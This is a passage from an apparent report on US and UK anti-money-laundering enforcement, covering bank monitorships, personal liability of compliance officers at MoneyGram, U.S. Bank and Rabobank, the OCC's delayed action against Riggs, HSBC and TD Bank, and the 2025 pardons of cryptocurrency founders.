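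The outcome measure is also imperfect, because researchers can count only violations that someone discovers. A monitor may uncover more violations, which would hide part of the benefit. Agencies may also hold off on new cases while a monitor is working, which would make the benefit look too large. The pattern is still believable, because a company has good reason to comply while someone is checking and may later cut the staff and budgets it added.

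The Justice Department has known about the lack of evidence since at least 2009, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no measures of whether its deferred and non-prosecution agreements improved companies' behaviour. The GAO recommended that the department develop some.

Duke law professor Veronica Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public should be told how monitorships turn out. A short public statement of whether the monitor certified the programme and which recommendations remained unfinished would answer the main question about HSBC's last year of monitoring without revealing how to evade the bank's controls.

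### Cost, independence and scope

Companies often object to the cost of monitors. In 2007 a medical-device maker disclosed that its monitor, the firm of former attorney general John Ashcroft, might charge between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months' work. Companies also complained to the GAO about fees and the amount of work monitors did. Cost was among the reasons the Justice Department narrowed its use of monitors in 2025. Still, it is reasonable to make the company that broke the law pay for detailed testing. Khanna and Dickinson note in *The Corporate Monitor* that monitors let agencies oversee more companies with limited resources.

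Ashcroft's appointment also created a conflict of interest, because the federal prosecutor who chose his firm had once worked for him. In 2008 the Justice Department told prosecutors to avoid such conflicts and to have a committee consider candidates for monitor. These rules reduce favouritism by prosecutors, but the company still pays the monitor.

An earlier review at Standard Chartered had shown how a bank can influence a reviewer it pays. Under a 2004 agreement with its regulators, the bank hired Deloitte's consulting arm to review transactions at its New York branch. Deloitte removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. The recommendation concerned a type of payment message that banks could use to evade money-laundering controls. In 2013 Deloitte paid NYDFS $10 million and agreed to take no new consulting work at NYDFS-regulated banks for one year.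 NYDFS found no evidence that Deloitte had knowingly helped launder money.

Standard Chartered also paid its monitor, Navigant, whose findings led to a $300 million penalty against the bank. Reporting directly to a regulator that is willing to act probably protects a monitor's independence better than a ban on working for the company afterwards.

Companies also complain about scope, worrying that monitors may keep finding new subjects to investigate. Justice Department guidance limits the job to reducing the risk of the same misconduct recurring. At Standard Chartered, the danger was too narrow a scope. Its first monitor closely tested the software in New York while the Dubai branch was still accepting faxes from Iran.

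## When compliance officers and executives are held personally liable

A monitor can report that managers are resisting compliance, as HSBC's did, but only the authorities can punish those managers. In the American cases so far, the founders of Binance and BitMEX and several TD Bank employees who took bribes pleaded guilty, but no senior executive of HSBC, Danske Bank or TD Bank did. When the authorities have pursued senior compliance staff, they have mostly sought civil penalties, with modest results.

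### The legal routes to a person

Prosecutors can charge an individual with the same Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) offences as a firm, but they must prove that that person acted wilfully in the criminal sense. FinCEN can impose civil penalties for recklessness alone, and can also ask a federal court to bar someone from working in finance.

Banking supervisors have separate powers. To ban someone from the industry, the OCC must prove three things, according to the OCC's *Final Decision on Respondent's Application for an Award of Attorney's Fees*:

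- **Misconduct:** the person broke a law or took part in an unsafe banking practice, for example.
- **Effect:** the misconduct harmed the bank, probably will harm it, put depositors at risk or benefited the person.
- **Culpability:** the person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The OCC can impose some fines without proving dishonesty, but it must still show a breach of law or a reckless practice.

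Firms can also withhold or take back pay, as HSBC and TD Bank did. Since 2021, anyone convicted of a BSA offence committed while working at a financial institution must repay any bonus received in the year of the offence or the year after. The rule does not affect executives whom prosecutors never charge.

### Thomas Haider and the MoneyGram outlets

MoneyGram itself settled with prosecutors in 2012. Two years later, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, its chief compliance officer from 2003 to May 2008. Haider had run both the fraud department, which collected thousands of complaints from cheated customers, and the anti-money-laundering (AML) department, which filed suspicious activity reports (SARs).

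In April 2007 the director of fraud sent Haider spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets. They accounted for about 58% of reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months, and every one showed signs that Haider and his staff considered strong evidence of complicity. James Ugoh owned or ran four of the outlets, which had drawn 150 complaints about losses of more than $300,000. He later admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

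Haider had the final say on closing outlets, but left most of the 49 open after the sales department objected. Sales also blocked a policy for disciplining outlets with many complaints. The analysts who filed SARs generally did not see the fraud department's counts, because Haider had organised the AML programme that way. He eventually admitted all this, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

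Haider first asked a court to dismiss the case. He argued that only the company could break the AML programme rule, because the law requires "each financial institution" to have a programme and does not mention individuals there, whereas the section on SARs does. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2016), Judge David Doty looked instead at the section on penalties. It covers officers and employees who wilfully violate any part of the law except two listed provisions, and the programme rule is not one of those two.

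WilmerHale's *AML Litigation and Individual Liability* (2016) described Doty's ruling in the Haider case as apparently the first court decision in a FinCEN civil action. Doty allowed the case to go ahead but did not decide whether Haider was liable. He also rejected Haider's due process complaint for the time being, because FinCEN could not collect any money until it had won in court.

Haider settled in May 2017 for $250,000, a quarter of the original penalty. FinCEN had wanted to bar him from every kind of financial institution, but the settlement barred him only from compliance work at money transmitters, for three years. It also ended his counterclaim that the government had leaked its investigation to the media, according to Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017). The law firm believed the $250,000 was FinCEN's largest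 penalty against an individual at that time.

Delay had weakened the case because the six-year limit on penalties meant FinCEN could count only Haider's last 190 days at MoneyGram, a period that began seven months after he received the spreadsheets. At $25,000 a day, the maximum penalty for programme failures was $4.75 million. It would have been roughly ten times as much if the case had covered his full five years in the job.

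### Michael LaFontaine and the cap on alerts

In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. For at least five years, the bank had capped the number of alerts its software could produce about suspicious transactions. A cap like this hides a staff shortage as well as crime, because transactions that never trigger an alert are not counted as unreviewed work. U.S. Bank did not have enough staff to review even the capped number of alerts.

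LaFontaine had plenty of warning. Two subordinates told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and internal memos described the AML staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC warned the bank several times that basing the caps on staffing levels could lead to enforcement action, and FinCEN had already penalised other banks for doing so.

FinCEN fined U.S. Bank $185 million in February 2018. TD Bank's staff studied a competitor's settlement that year, very probably U.S. Bank's, but did not fix their own testing.

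Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020) shows how rare such cases are, since the first came when the Bank Secrecy Act was fifty years old. According to ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, some people thought the penalty might be illegal because, in their view, only AML officers and the board answer for gaps in a programme. Doty's reading of the law suggests the penalty was legal, since the penalty section covers officers and employees whatever their title. LaFontaine, the officer penalised, settled, so no court considered the objection.

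### Rabobank and the missing report

Rabobank's executives faced a different accusation, that they had misled the bank's regulator. The Dutch bank's California subsidiary had branches near the Mexican border that relied heavily on cash from Mexico. Its staff kept a "Verified List" of customers whose alerts did not need review, even if the customers' activity had changed dramatically. The list grew from fewer than 10 customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 in 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*.

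The OCC began examining the bank's controls in November 2012. Lynn Sullivan, the new chief compliance officer, had already found serious deficiencies, and a draft report by the consultancy Crowe Horwath confirmed them in early 2013. In late February the bank put Sullivan on leave, for reasons that remain unclear, and brought back her predecessor, Laura Akahoshi, who had once been an OCC examiner. The OCC's *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action* describes what happened after Sullivan told the OCC about Crowe's work on 18 March:

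- **21 March:** An examiner asked for the report. Akahoshi replied the next day that Crowe had not completed an assessment and that the bank had suspended the project before any report came out.
- **25 March:** The examiner asked for anything managers had received, even a partial version. Akahoshi told the general counsel, Daniel Weiss, that it was "all the better" if he had no copy, since they could then truthfully say they could not find one. Weiss and another employee each sent her the draft soon afterwards. Her reply to the examiner that day discussed only a slide presentation, and she attached neither the slides nor the draft.
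- **8 April:** A senior OCC official telephoned the chief executive, John Ryan. The bank handed over the report and the slides ten days later.

In February 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring with former executives to obstruct the examination. It forfeited $368.7 million and paid the OCC another $50 million. A judge imposed the maximum fine of $500,000 and two years' probation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California (2018). The bank also admitted demoting or dismissing two employees who had questioned its AML programme.

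The individuals fared much better. The OCC (2019) settled with Weiss, and Brasseur (2022) reported Ryan's fine in the trade publication *Compliance Week*.

| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| George Martin | Vice-president | Deferred prosecution agreement in 2017 for aiding the AML failures |
| Daniel Weiss | General counsel | Industry ban and $50,000 penalty in 2019 |
| John Ryan | Chief executive | $20,000 penalty in 2022 |
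| Laura Akahoshi | Chief compliance officer | Case dismissed in 2023 |

The OCC had sought an industry ban and a $50,000 penalty against Akahoshi. It paused the case for a criminal investigation, which ended in September 2018 when the Justice Department decided not to prosecute anyone associated with the bank. One judge's retirement and a Supreme Court ruling on how agencies appoint their in-house judges delayed the case further. In 2022 another judge recommended a ban and a $30,000 penalty without holding a hearing.

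Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, rejected the recommendation in April 2023. Akahoshi had testified that she answered honestly and relied on Ryan and Weiss, who knew more about Crowe's work. Ryan had testified that he regarded the slides as the official document. Hsu ruled that the judge could not decide what Akahoshi believed without a hearing. He doubted that witnesses would accurately remember their thinking more than ten years after the emails, so he dismissed the case "reluctantly" and stressed that he was not vindicating her.

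The OCC might have proved dishonesty at a hearing if it had acted sooner. It had the emails for years but did not file charges until April 2018, five years after Akahoshi wrote them.

### Why executives of large banks avoid conviction

Who is held personally liable depends partly on how knowledge is divided within a company. A company can be guilty through the acts of its employees, but each employee answers only for what he or she knew and did. That protects senior executives at a bank with as many layers of management as Danske. By contrast, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, and TD Bank's bribed branch staff took part in the misconduct themselves.

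This explanation fits boards better than compliance chiefs. Haider had the spreadsheets, LaFontaine had the memos, and TD Bank's AML chief had written about the bank's underspending himself. Intent is harder to prove in such cases than in bribery, because under-funding a department or leaving an outlet open can be either a crime or a bad business decision, and a manager can say that he thought the controls were good enough.

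Prosecutors do not need to show that an executive took part in laundering. BitMEX's founders pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to maintain an AML programme, an offence that HSBC had admitted as a company. If a bank acted wilfully, some of its people must usually have known enough to justify investigating them. But a bank can admit wilfulness in a settlement and pay with its shareholders' money, while an executive facing prison has a strong reason to contest it. Founders are in a weaker position because they often need to settle to save a company they own.

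Prosecutors can get a large payment and a public admission from a bank with little risk, while a trial of its executives could end in an embarrassing acquittal. That may be why they went no further than the bank in the Rabobank case, even though it had admitted that three executives agreed to obstruct a regulatory examination. Prosecutors have not publicly explained the decision. The difficulty of proving intent is a good reason not to charge most directors, but a weaker reason not to charge managers who received written warnings and had the power to act on them.

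### Britain's senior managers regime

Britain has tried to prevent executives from blaming one another by assigning responsibilities in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had used collective decisions to avoid personal blame. Since March 2016 the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to write a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and to keep a map of who runs which part of the business. One named manager must answer for the bank's defences against financial crime. Regulators must approve senior managers, including the officer who handles money-laundering reports, before they start. The regime expanded in 2019 to cover most other financial firms.

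When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred. It must prove that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

Regulators have seldom used these powers against senior bankers, and the best-known cases did not involve money laundering. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a failed computer migration. In 2016 they imposed a £17,900 fine and a ban on the AML officer of Sonali Bank's British arm, but for conduct under the previous rules. When the Financial Conduct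 Authority fined Starling and Monzo for weak financial-crime controls, it announced no penalties against their managers.

The regime may still change behaviour even with few fines, because a manager with a named responsibility has a reason to keep records and ask questions. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but this is weak evidence because they were answering their own supervisor. A statement of responsibilities shows whom to question after a failure, but the regulator still has to prove that the person acted unreasonably.

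### Does liability drive good officers away?

Banking Exchange's *MoneyGram/Haider case* asked whether the Haider penalty would discourage compliance officers or push them to perform better. Critics fear that capable people will avoid the job if they can be ruined for a company's failures, particularly when others control the budget. FinCEN's acting director argued in 2017 that punishing Haider strengthened the compliance profession by showing that it did not tolerate conduct like his.

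A careful officer has little to fear from these penalties. Haider and LaFontaine each had specific warnings and enough seniority to act on them, and neither was penalized for an honest mistake or a missed alert. Liability could help an officer in Haider's position, who could tell the sales department that leaving an outlet open might end his career. There is no good evidence that these cases caused officers to leave, although banks would probably not notice if the cases had deterred people from applying.

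The cost of defending a case is a more serious concern. Akahoshi claimed more than $4 million in legal fees and expenses, over 80 times the penalty the OCC had sought. The OCC refused to pay in November 2025, finding that it had been justified in bringing the case. In a federal appeals court, her lawyers called the action "ruinous" (Price, 2026, *Ex-Rabobank Officer Pushes OCC Again For $4M In Fee Fight*). In May 2026 the OCC was still opposing the claim and questioning whether it was excessive (Price, 2026, *OCC Pushes Back On Ex-Rabobank Officer's $4M Fee Bid*). Innocent officers could face the same expense, so faster cases would protect them as well as make it easier to punish those at fault.

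Compliance officers also have reason to fear their employers. Sullivan lost her post at Rabobank within months of identifying the bank's problems, and had to use a personal email account to tell the OCC about the report. Ryan, who ran the bank, paid $20,000. If regulators pursue only compliance officers, they leave alone the executives who set budgets and overrule warnings.

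## Why US supervisors let known failures continue for years

Examiners usually knew that a bank's anti-money-laundering controls were weak long before anyone punished it. At Riggs Bank in Washington, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) listed problems in 1997, but the agency issued no formal order until 2003. The OCC criticized HSBC's American subsidiary in examinations for six years before acting in 2010. TD Bank paid a penalty in 2013 and left its monitoring almost unchanged until 2022.

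### Riggs Bank and its customers

Riggs, a bank known for serving embassies and foreign leaders, held between $4 million and $8 million at a time for Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), senior directors travelled to Chile in 1994 to ask for his business. The bank later set up offshore companies to hold his money and altered the names on his personal accounts. While he was detained in Britain and a court order covered his bank accounts, Riggs moved $1.6 million for him from London to the United States.

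The subcommittee first found at least six Pinochet accounts at Riggs. According to Zagaris (2005), a supplementary report in March 2005 traced at least 125 accounts that Pinochet and his associates had used at Riggs and other institutions.

Riggs's largest customer was the government of Equatorial Guinea, an oil-producing country in Central Africa. By 2003 the government, its officials and their relatives held $400 million to $700 million in more than 60 accounts. The president and his wife controlled accounts that took in nearly $13 million in cash over three years. Riggs also sent more than $35 million from the country's oil account to two companies it knew nothing about, and Senate investigators suspected that the president controlled at least one of them. The bank's account manager moved over $1 million of the oil money to a company his own wife owned. Riggs did not classify any of these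 accounts as high-risk until October 2003.

### Satisfactory ratings for a failing programme

OCC examiners saw the underlying weaknesses early and reported them nearly every year.

| Date | What examiners found at Riggs | What the OCC did |
|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | Weak controls and training; no system for spotting suspicious wire transfers | Rated AML work satisfactory |
| June 1998 | Poor information about private-banking customers | Rated it adequate |
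| July 1999 | Weak audits and training; computer systems that missed unusual transactions | Rated embassy banking's AML work satisfactory |
| October 2000 | Repeated problems with audits, training and customer records | Rated AML work satisfactory |
| 2001 | Deficiencies described in three examination reports | Took no enforcement action |
| 2002 | Pinochet accounts that Riggs had concealed for two years | Took no enforcement action and issued no final report |
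| July 2003 | The same deficiencies, found while reviewing Saudi accounts | Issued its first order |
| May 2004 | Failure to comply with that order | Issued a second order and a $25 million penalty |

R. Ashley Lee, the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs from 1998 to 2002, defended the rating from 2000. He told Senate staff that Riggs planned to fix the problems and already had the necessary systems, although it wasn't using them. In 2001 he advised his superiors against formal action because the bank had promised to improve, and the OCC's enforcement staff went along with him.

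Two examiners said that in July 2002 Lee told them to keep their work on the Pinochet accounts out of the OCC's electronic files. Lee testified that he did not remember giving the instruction, Probe International (2004) reported. Fox News' *Senators Probe Bank's Role in Pinochet Scandal* reported that Senator Carl Levin called this "a very direct conflict on a very critical point" and wanted the Justice Department to investigate.

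On 8 August 2002 Lee withdrew from supervising Riggs because the bank had approached him about a job. He joined the bank in October and later became its chief risk officer. OCC rules barred former staff from meeting the agency for two years without permission, but Lee attended several meetings about Riggs's AML problems without asking.

Newspapers finally prompted the OCC to act. In November 2002 they began reporting possible links between Riggs accounts and the September 11 attacks, and the OCC examined the bank's Saudi accounts. A January 2003 article about Equatorial Guinea, together with the Senate investigation, led to another examination, which uncovered more misconduct.

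FinCEN imposed its own $25 million penalty on Riggs alongside the OCC's in May 2004, and one payment satisfied both. FinCEN found that the bank had filed about 33 suspicious activity reports (SARs) late or not at all, and that these covered at least $98 million in transactions. In January 2005 Riggs pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions and agreed to a $16 million fine.

By then Riggs was being sold to PNC, a larger bank based in Pittsburgh, which had agreed to buy it the day after the Senate hearing in July 2004. PNC lowered its price after the plea and completed the purchase in May 2005, and the Riggs name disappeared. The shareholders therefore lost money through both the penalties and the lower price.

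### HSBC's 83 recorded problems

Comptroller John Hawke, who ran the OCC, admitted that it had failed at Riggs. The OCC (2004) announced a review of why it had failed and whether its supervision of other banks had similar shortcomings. In July 2004, HSBC Bank USA came under OCC supervision when it switched from a state charter to a national one.

The subsidiary had already signed a written agreement in 2003 with its previous supervisors, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the state's banking department. The agreement required fuller customer profiles and better monitoring of transfers for suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

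The OCC ended the agreement in February 2006. A year later the bank had fewer AML employees than it had planned. When the top compliance officer for North America left, executives gave the job to the region's general counsel on top of her existing work, mainly to save money. The bank's software also skipped most wire transfers, although the agreement had required better monitoring of them.

In July 2012 the Senate subcommittee published a second long investigation, this time of HSBC. It found that by 2010 OCC examiners had recorded at least 83 AML "matters requiring attention", the OCC's term for problems that a bank's management must correct. Yet the agency took no enforcement action against HSBC in its first six years as the bank's supervisor.

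AML failures continued partly because of how the OCC classified them. Other federal banking regulators counted them when rating a bank's management, which is part of its overall safety rating. The OCC counted them towards a separate consumer compliance rating, alongside matters such as fair lending. A poor safety rating can raise a bank's deposit-insurance premiums and delay its acquisitions, so directors work hard to avoid one. HSBC's directors therefore had less to fear from a long list of AML problems.

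The OCC also tended to examine one business unit at a time. Each time, examiners found a few problems that looked fixable, and the agency rarely asked whether together they meant that the whole programme had failed. It changed its approach in 2009, after learning of two criminal investigations involving the bank. After a much broader examination, the OCC sent the bank a 31-page letter in September 2010 criticising a backlog of more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts, among many other failures. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued formal orders the next month.

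### What the public knows about TD Bank

Nobody has published a comparable account of the OCC's work at TD Bank. When the Justice Department announced the bank's plea in October 2024, it said federal regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about TD's transaction monitoring. The OCC (2024) said the bank had "repeatedly failed to take appropriate and timely corrective action" over highly suspicious activity. These statements show that examiners noticed problems and that TD did not fix them in time, but not when examiners first raised each problem or why the OCC waited to impose a public order.

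Banking analyst Karen Petrou blamed the supervisors in American Banker's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope*. She described "absolutely blaring sirens going back 11 years" and said that because the agencies had missed them, TD grew into a bank they were afraid to close. By the time she spoke, prosecutors had assembled the evidence in one document, which made the warnings easier to see. Supervisors also had options short of closure, such as ordering TD in 2015 to monitor more transactions, which would not have endangered the financial system.

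Supervisors do seem to have put pressure on TD privately, by withholding approval for an acquisition. In 2022 TD agreed to buy First Horizon, a Tennessee bank, for $13.4 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats urged the OCC in a letter that June to block the purchase, but their concern was TD's treatment of ordinary customers, not money laundering. The banks abandoned the deal in May 2023 because TD could not say when regulators would approve it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the regulators were worried about how TD handled suspicious transactions. If so, they stopped TD from growing by acquisition 17 months before the OCC capped its assets, while its customers and most investors still knew little about the problem.

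The Treasury's inspector general, who audits the OCC, has added little. In April 2016, its office began an audit of how the OCC supervised American branches of foreign banks, including its AML examinations. It dropped the audit nine years later because, according to Battle (2025) in *Termination Memorandum*, the rules had changed too much for the work to be useful. The auditors had found that examiners followed the guidance of the time but left no record that a supervisor had reviewed their work, as OCC policy required. The audit would not have covered TD's main American bank anyway, because it is a separate national bank and not a branch. The law requires an inspector general to investigate when a failed bank causes large losses to the deposit-insurance fund, but TD did not fail.

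### Which explanations fit the three banks

Supervisors' reliance on banks' promises could explain the delay in all three cases. Lee cited Riggs's promises when he rated the bank and again when he advised against action. The OCC kept asking HSBC's management to correct individual problems as the number of problems grew. TD had good reason to promise improvement after its 2013 penalty, but examiners still had to repeat their concerns.

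Accepting a bank's promise to improve is also much less work than seeking an order. At Riggs, the lead examiner had to recommend formal action to a committee in Washington, which passed serious cases to a deputy comptroller and then to the comptroller. A promise gave everyone along this chain a reason to wait until the next examination. Waiting is sensible the first time, because many banks do repair their controls, but it is much harder to justify once examiners find the same problem again.

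Escalation rules also mattered, but the law was stricter than the OCC's behaviour suggests. Since 1986 it has required a bank's supervisor to issue a cease-and-desist order if the bank has no adequate AML programme or fails to correct a programme problem that the supervisor has already reported. Riggs seems to have met the second condition by October 2000, when examiners called its failures repeat concerns. The OCC avoided the duty by rating the programme satisfactory. At HSBC it recorded dozens of separate problems without finding that the programme as a whole broke the law. The weakness was therefore the OCC's freedom to decide what counted as a failed programme. Whether it used that freedom in the same way at TD is unknown.

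Secrecy made delay easier. Federal law keeps examination reports confidential, partly because news of a bank's weaknesses could frighten depositors. Even a bank's own directors may hear too little. According to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions*, the OCC left significant discussion of AML failures out of several reports to Riggs's board and ignored a staff examiner who pleaded for a closer look. The OCC acted on Riggs after press reports, which suggests that publicity would have brought action sooner. Secrecy explains why nobody else pressed the agency, but it does not explain why the OCC, which already had the facts, did not act on its own.

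Career ties cannot be the general cause, because neither the Senate's account of HSBC nor the public record on TD contains anything like Lee's move to Riggs. That move is the most troubling episode in any of these cases, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that he had become more of an advocate for Riggs than a regulator. But his superiors accepted his advice in 2001, and they took no action over the Pinochet accounts after he had withdrawn from the case.

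As an explanation, poor information sharing fits the HSBC case best. HSBC's London headquarters kept the Mexican problems from the American subsidiary, so the OCC could not learn of them from the subsidiary's files. A single tip from criminal investigators led the OCC to change course in 2009. In the Riggs case, the OCC had plenty of information of its own. The agencies acted together against TD in 2024, but outsiders cannot tell how early they began sharing information.

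Banks also kept information from their examiners. Riggs hid the Pinochet accounts, and TD's executives misled the OCC about Zelle payments. This is a fair defence for examiners who missed a particular customer or product, but not for tolerating the weak training, audits and monitoring that they had already recorded.

### Reforms after Riggs and HSBC

Since December 2004, federal law has required a senior examiner at a bank to wait a year after leaving the agency before taking a job there. Violators can face a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry. The law would have barred Lee's move. The banking agencies also agreed in 2004 to tell FinCEN about significant violations, and in 2005 they adopted a common manual for AML examinations. In 2007 they published a joint policy on when the law obliged them to issue an order, but they kept the power to judge whether a problem was serious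 enough to require one.

These reforms did not prevent the OCC's failure at HSBC, which mostly came after them. Thomas Curry, who had become comptroller three months earlier, told the Senate subcommittee in July 2012 that the OCC would start counting AML failures in its rating of a bank's management. In 2014 the agency tightened its procedures for following up matters requiring attention. In May 2023 it added a policy under which it could restrict the growth of banks with persistent weaknesses.

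TD left its monitoring largely unchanged for most of this period, which is strong evidence that the changes of 2012 and 2014 did not make the OCC act quickly enough. It is weaker evidence against the 2023 policy, because the OCC capped TD's assets the following year. By then the OCC was willing to impose a much harsher sanction than it had used against HSBC, but it acted only after the laundering had taken place.

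Two of the subcommittee's 2004 proposals would have addressed the delay more directly. It asked regulators to consider mandatory enforcement within a fixed period against any bank with major, repeated AML violations, and to publish a yearly assessment of each bank's AML controls. But a fixed deadline could force an order against a bank that had almost finished its fixes, and a published assessment might show criminals which banks had weak controls. Regulators could reduce the second risk by publishing only a grade and the number of overdue fixes. At HSBC, even that would have let shareholders and other banks see the number growing years before the OCC's order.

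## Pardons and narrower enforcement in the United States from 2025

As the OCC's record at Riggs and HSBC shows, American enforcement depends heavily on what officials choose to punish. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he pardoned cryptocurrency founders who had pleaded guilty, and federal agencies narrowed the range of failures they would pursue. Banks and exchanges did not get back the billions they had already paid, but the administration easily undid some convictions and monitorships.

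### What the pardons removed

On 27 March 2025 Trump pardoned BitMEX's founders, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed, and a former employee, Gregory Dwyer. He also pardoned HDR Global Trading, the company behind the exchange, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2025). Rahman notes in *President Trump pardons BitMEX* (2025) that this was the first corporate pardon of Trump's second term.

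A full presidential pardon forgives a federal crime and ends the rest of the sentence, including any unpaid fine. It does not normally return money already paid. The Supreme Court held in 1877 that once forfeited money has reached the Treasury, only Congress can return it.

The founders therefore gained little beyond a clean record. They had been sentenced in 2022, and Hayes's two years of probation should have ended before the pardon. BitMEX may have gained much more, because a judge had fined it $100 million only that January. If it had not yet paid, the pardon cancelled the debt. The pardon did not affect the separate $100 million that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had ordered BitMEX to pay in 2021, since that was a civil case.

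Delo called the pardon a vindication and said prosecutors should never have charged him under "an obscure, antiquated law", according to *President Trump Pardons Arthur Hayes, 2 Other BitMEX Co-Founders*. But a pardon is not a ruling that the defendant was innocent or that the law did not apply, and all three founders had admitted the offence in court.

Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, on 22 October 2025. Zhao had already served his four months in prison, and his $150 million settlement with the CFTC was civil. The pardon may have freed him from the three-year ban on managing Binance, but this is uncertain because the ban came from his agreement with prosecutors.

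Binance itself received no pardon. Its guilty plea, $4.3 billion settlement and two monitors remained in place. When reporters asked whether the pardon would let Binance return to the United States, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Murray (2025), in *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*. In its civil settlement with FinCEN, which the pardon did not change, Binance had promised to leave the country.

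### The reasons for pardoning Zhao

According to The Washington Times (2025), Leavitt said the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao in a "war on cryptocurrency" despite "no allegations of fraud or identifiable victims". Trump said people had told him that what Zhao did was "not even a crime", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Leavitt described the charge accurately, but her argument would excuse most failures to run an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme, since the offence does not require an identifiable victim. The thieves who moved stolen cryptocurrency through Binance had victims, though prosecutors did not charge Zhao with the thefts.

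Critics suspected another motive. Trump and his sons had launched a cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, which brought Trump more than $57 million in a year, according to PBS's *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*. World Liberty issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Brownell (2025) reported in *Binance nears deal to drop U.S. oversight requirement following US$4.3B settlement* that Binance promoted USD1 and wrote its code. An investment fund in the United Arab Emirates then planned to buy a stake in Binance with $2 billion in USD1.

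That purchase could be valuable to World Liberty because a stablecoin's issuer typically invests the dollars customers pay for the coins and keeps the interest. At a 4% rate, $2 billion earns $80 million a year for as long as the coins stay in circulation.

Zhao had said publicly that he asked Trump for a pardon. Representative Sean Casten and 27 other House Democrats condemned the pardon (Office of Rep. Casten, *Casten, 27 House Dems Condemn Pardon of Binance Founder*). Leavitt sidestepped a question about the conflict of interest and said the president was using his constitutional authority.

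The business ties are a serious conflict of interest, but they do not prove that Trump granted the pardon in return for help with USD1. He said he did not believe he had ever met Zhao. He had pardoned BitMEX's founders seven months earlier, so sympathy for the industry could explain both pardons. Whatever the motive, Zhao was the most senior person convicted in any of these AML cases, and he was pardoned less than two years after he was sentenced.

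### Fewer cryptocurrency cases

Between the two sets of pardons, the Justice Department changed which cryptocurrency cases it would bring. On 7 April 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, disbanded the department's National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team. He wrote in a memo that "The Department of Justice is not a digital assets regulator," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Scales Back Cryptocurrency Enforcement* (2025).

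Under the memo, prosecutors were to stop targeting exchanges for what their users did, according to Fenwick's *DOJ Memo Refocuses Digital Assets Enforcement Priorities, Dissolves Crypto-Enforcement Unit*. They were to concentrate on people who cheated investors or used cryptocurrency to commit crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. They were also not to charge regulatory violations involving digital assets except in special circumstances.

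The law firm Pillsbury thought the practical effect might be limited, and the department's later guidance supports that view. In *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, issued in May, Galeotti (2025) kept wilful violations that help serious criminals among the Criminal Division's priorities and gave the highest priority to cases involving cartels, terrorist groups or sanctions evasion. A case like Binance's would probably still be a priority, because its managers deliberately avoided controls while drug markets and Iranian customers used the exchange. Prosecutors would be more likely to pass over a company like BitMEX, which they had charged mainly with having no AML programme.

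### Monitors sent home early

Galeotti also made monitors harder to impose. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) required prosecutors to consider how much a repeat offence would hurt American interests, whether another regulator could do the monitor's job, how good the company's controls already were, and whether the company could test them itself.

Each new monitor would have capped hourly rates and a budget that the division had to approve. The monitor, the company and prosecutors would meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against "monitor overreach". Agreements with companies that cooperated were to last no more than three years except in very rare cases, and prosecutors were to regularly consider ending them sooner. HSBC's five-year agreement would have been hard to justify under this policy, and Standard Chartered's lasted more than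 eight years.

Galeotti argued that executives have a strong reason to comply even without a monitor, because when an agreement ends they must certify, under penalty of law, that their compliance programme works. But an executive could sign in good faith, relying on a softened audit like the one HSBC's monitor noticed.

The department also reviewed every existing monitorship. Companies and their monitors met senior officials separately to argue for or against continuing, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. It then ended these monitorships early:

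- **Glencore:** two units of the mining and trading group lost their monitors, who had cost $142 million in 2023 and 2024.
- **NatWest and Austal USA:** a subsidiary of the British bank and an American shipbuilder replaced their monitors with "enhanced compliance reporting", according to iTiger's *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight*.

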